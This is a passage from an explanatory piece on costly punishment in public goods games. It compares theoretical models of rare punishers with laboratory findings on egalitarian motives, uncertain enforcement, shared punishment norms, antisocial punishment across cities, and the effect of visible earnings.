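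That result matters for small minorities of punishers because one determined member can fine a defector when individuals can act alone, but under majority rule can do nothing until others join in. Requiring agreement, as in the model by Boyd and colleagues where punishers first signal their willingness, protects them from having to punish alone but also leaves the first few without influence.

### People who arrive willing to punish

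In laboratory experiments, everybody can punish from the beginning and a substantial minority will, so punishers do not start out rare. The victims of theft who each punished about 18% of the time, at a small loss to themselves, had not learned to punish by copying successful punishers.

Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, used six games with representative samples from Britain and the United States, totalling 2,010 people. The most common strategy was never to punish. The choices of those who did punish fitted egalitarian motives better than a wish to reform cheats. People with egalitarian motives may keep fining defectors who never change, which a punisher seeking profit would not do. This could explain why some people punish in one-off meetings, but it doesn't explain how the motive became common.

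Sousa (2010), in *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement*, found that sanctions could not promote cooperation in a public goods game if free riders often escaped them. Rare punishers create the same situation, because most defectors never meet one. Sousa's result fits the threshold in the two drivers' game, where the average fine has to exceed r before defectors lose by defecting.

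People also have ideas about when a fine is fair. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) studied a public goods game in which earlier decisions affect what players can do later. Successful groups seemed to share an understanding of when and how to punish from the start. Initial contributions strongly predicted a group's eventual success only in games without punishment. When players could punish, a shared understanding of punishment seems to have mattered more than high initial contributions.

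Norms can also work against cooperation. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* discusses experiments by Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues in which many students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens paid to fine people who had contributed more than they had. This was more common in places with weak norms of civic cooperation and weak rule of law. The option to punish can therefore help groups in some cities and harm groups in others. Most of the models exclude this behavior by assuming that only cooperators punish and only defectors are punished.

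The experiments also leave out the copying of higher earners, which eliminates rare punishers in the theory. A student who spends more on fines than the others goes home with less money but stays in the group until the last round. An experiment of 25 or 50 rounds can show that people are willing to punish and that fines change behaviour, but both could be true even if punishing was slowly dying out in the population.

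Alsobay and colleagues found one hint of that process. Longer games made punishment more beneficial when players could chat, but less so when they could also see one another's earnings. They suggest that people who see non-punishers earning more may lose the motivation to punish, though they also mention fear of retaliation, and their experiment does not separate the two explanations. If the first is right, punishers in the laboratory face the same pressure as punishers in the models, and that pressure is strongest when players can see one another's earnings.
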